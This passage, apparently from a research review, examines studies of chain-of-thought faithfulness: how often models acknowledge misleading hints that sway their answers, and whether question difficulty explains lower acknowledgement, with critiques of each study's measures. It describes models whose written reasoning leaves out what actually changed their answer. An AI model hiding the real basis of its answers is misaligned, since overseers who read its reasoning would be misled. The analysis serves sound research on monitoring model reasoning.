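Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and models that were more accurate without hints tended to acknowledge them more often (the rank correlation, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.76). We would expect this if models acknowledge hints less often on questions they find hard, but the more accurate models may also have had better training in other respects.

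The models' accuracies could help explain any gap in faithfulness between MMLU and GPQA. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale answered 91.9% of the MMLU questions and 88.9% of the GPQA questions correctly, while OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 79.5% and 49.2% correctly. If the gap comes from difficulty for the model, it should be small for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and large for OLMo-3-7B-Think. If it comes from the topic or style of GPQA, it should be similar for both.

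The measure can also create a gap between easy and hard benchmarks. Young counts a hint as influential whenever the model switches to the hinted option, but a model that is unsure of its answer may switch for other reasons. Suppose a hint truly changes 20 of every 100 answers on each benchmark, and the model acknowledges the hint in 16 of those 20. If one more answer switches to the hinted option by chance on the easy benchmark and ten more do on the hard one, the measured acknowledgment rates are 16 out of 21, or 76%, and 16 out of 30, or 53%. Young used settings that reduce random variation, but adding any text to a prompt can change an uncertain answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would measure how often this happens.

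#### Newer evidence on difficulty

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) labels individual pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful and names difficulty as one of the main causes of unfaithfulness. In its data, the reasoning was unfaithful for 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 correct ones (23%). That fits the claim, but a wrong answer doesn't always mean the question was hard, and a labeller who sees a wrong answer may look harder for faults in the reasoning.

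In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that Gemma-2-9B's answers depended more on the written reasoning when tasks were harder. They took correct written reasoning, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, listed here from easiest to hardest for that model. This result is compatible with *FaithCoT-Bench*, although the two seem at first to conflict, because an answer can depend on the written steps even when those steps leave out a hint.

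They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error inserted. But their difficulty variable ranks four groups of tasks: school mathematics, MMLU, one arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, and the rest of that benchmark. So the 98.8% measures differences between these groups, whatever causes them. The size of the gap is also uncertain. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% in the paper's own labels.

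Jia and Mu's comparison within MMLU is more convincing, as they say. Across 29 subjects with the same four-option format, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. That range cannot come from format, but it could still reflect differences in subject matter. A harmless edit to the reasoning would be a useful control here too, because any change may lead a model to get a hard question wrong.

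None of these studies settles whether difficulty lowers the rate at which models acknowledge hints. A direct test would compare acknowledgement on MMLU and GPQA questions with equal neutral pass rates, after correcting for random switches. Any remaining gap would have to come from topic, style or some other difference between the benchmarks.
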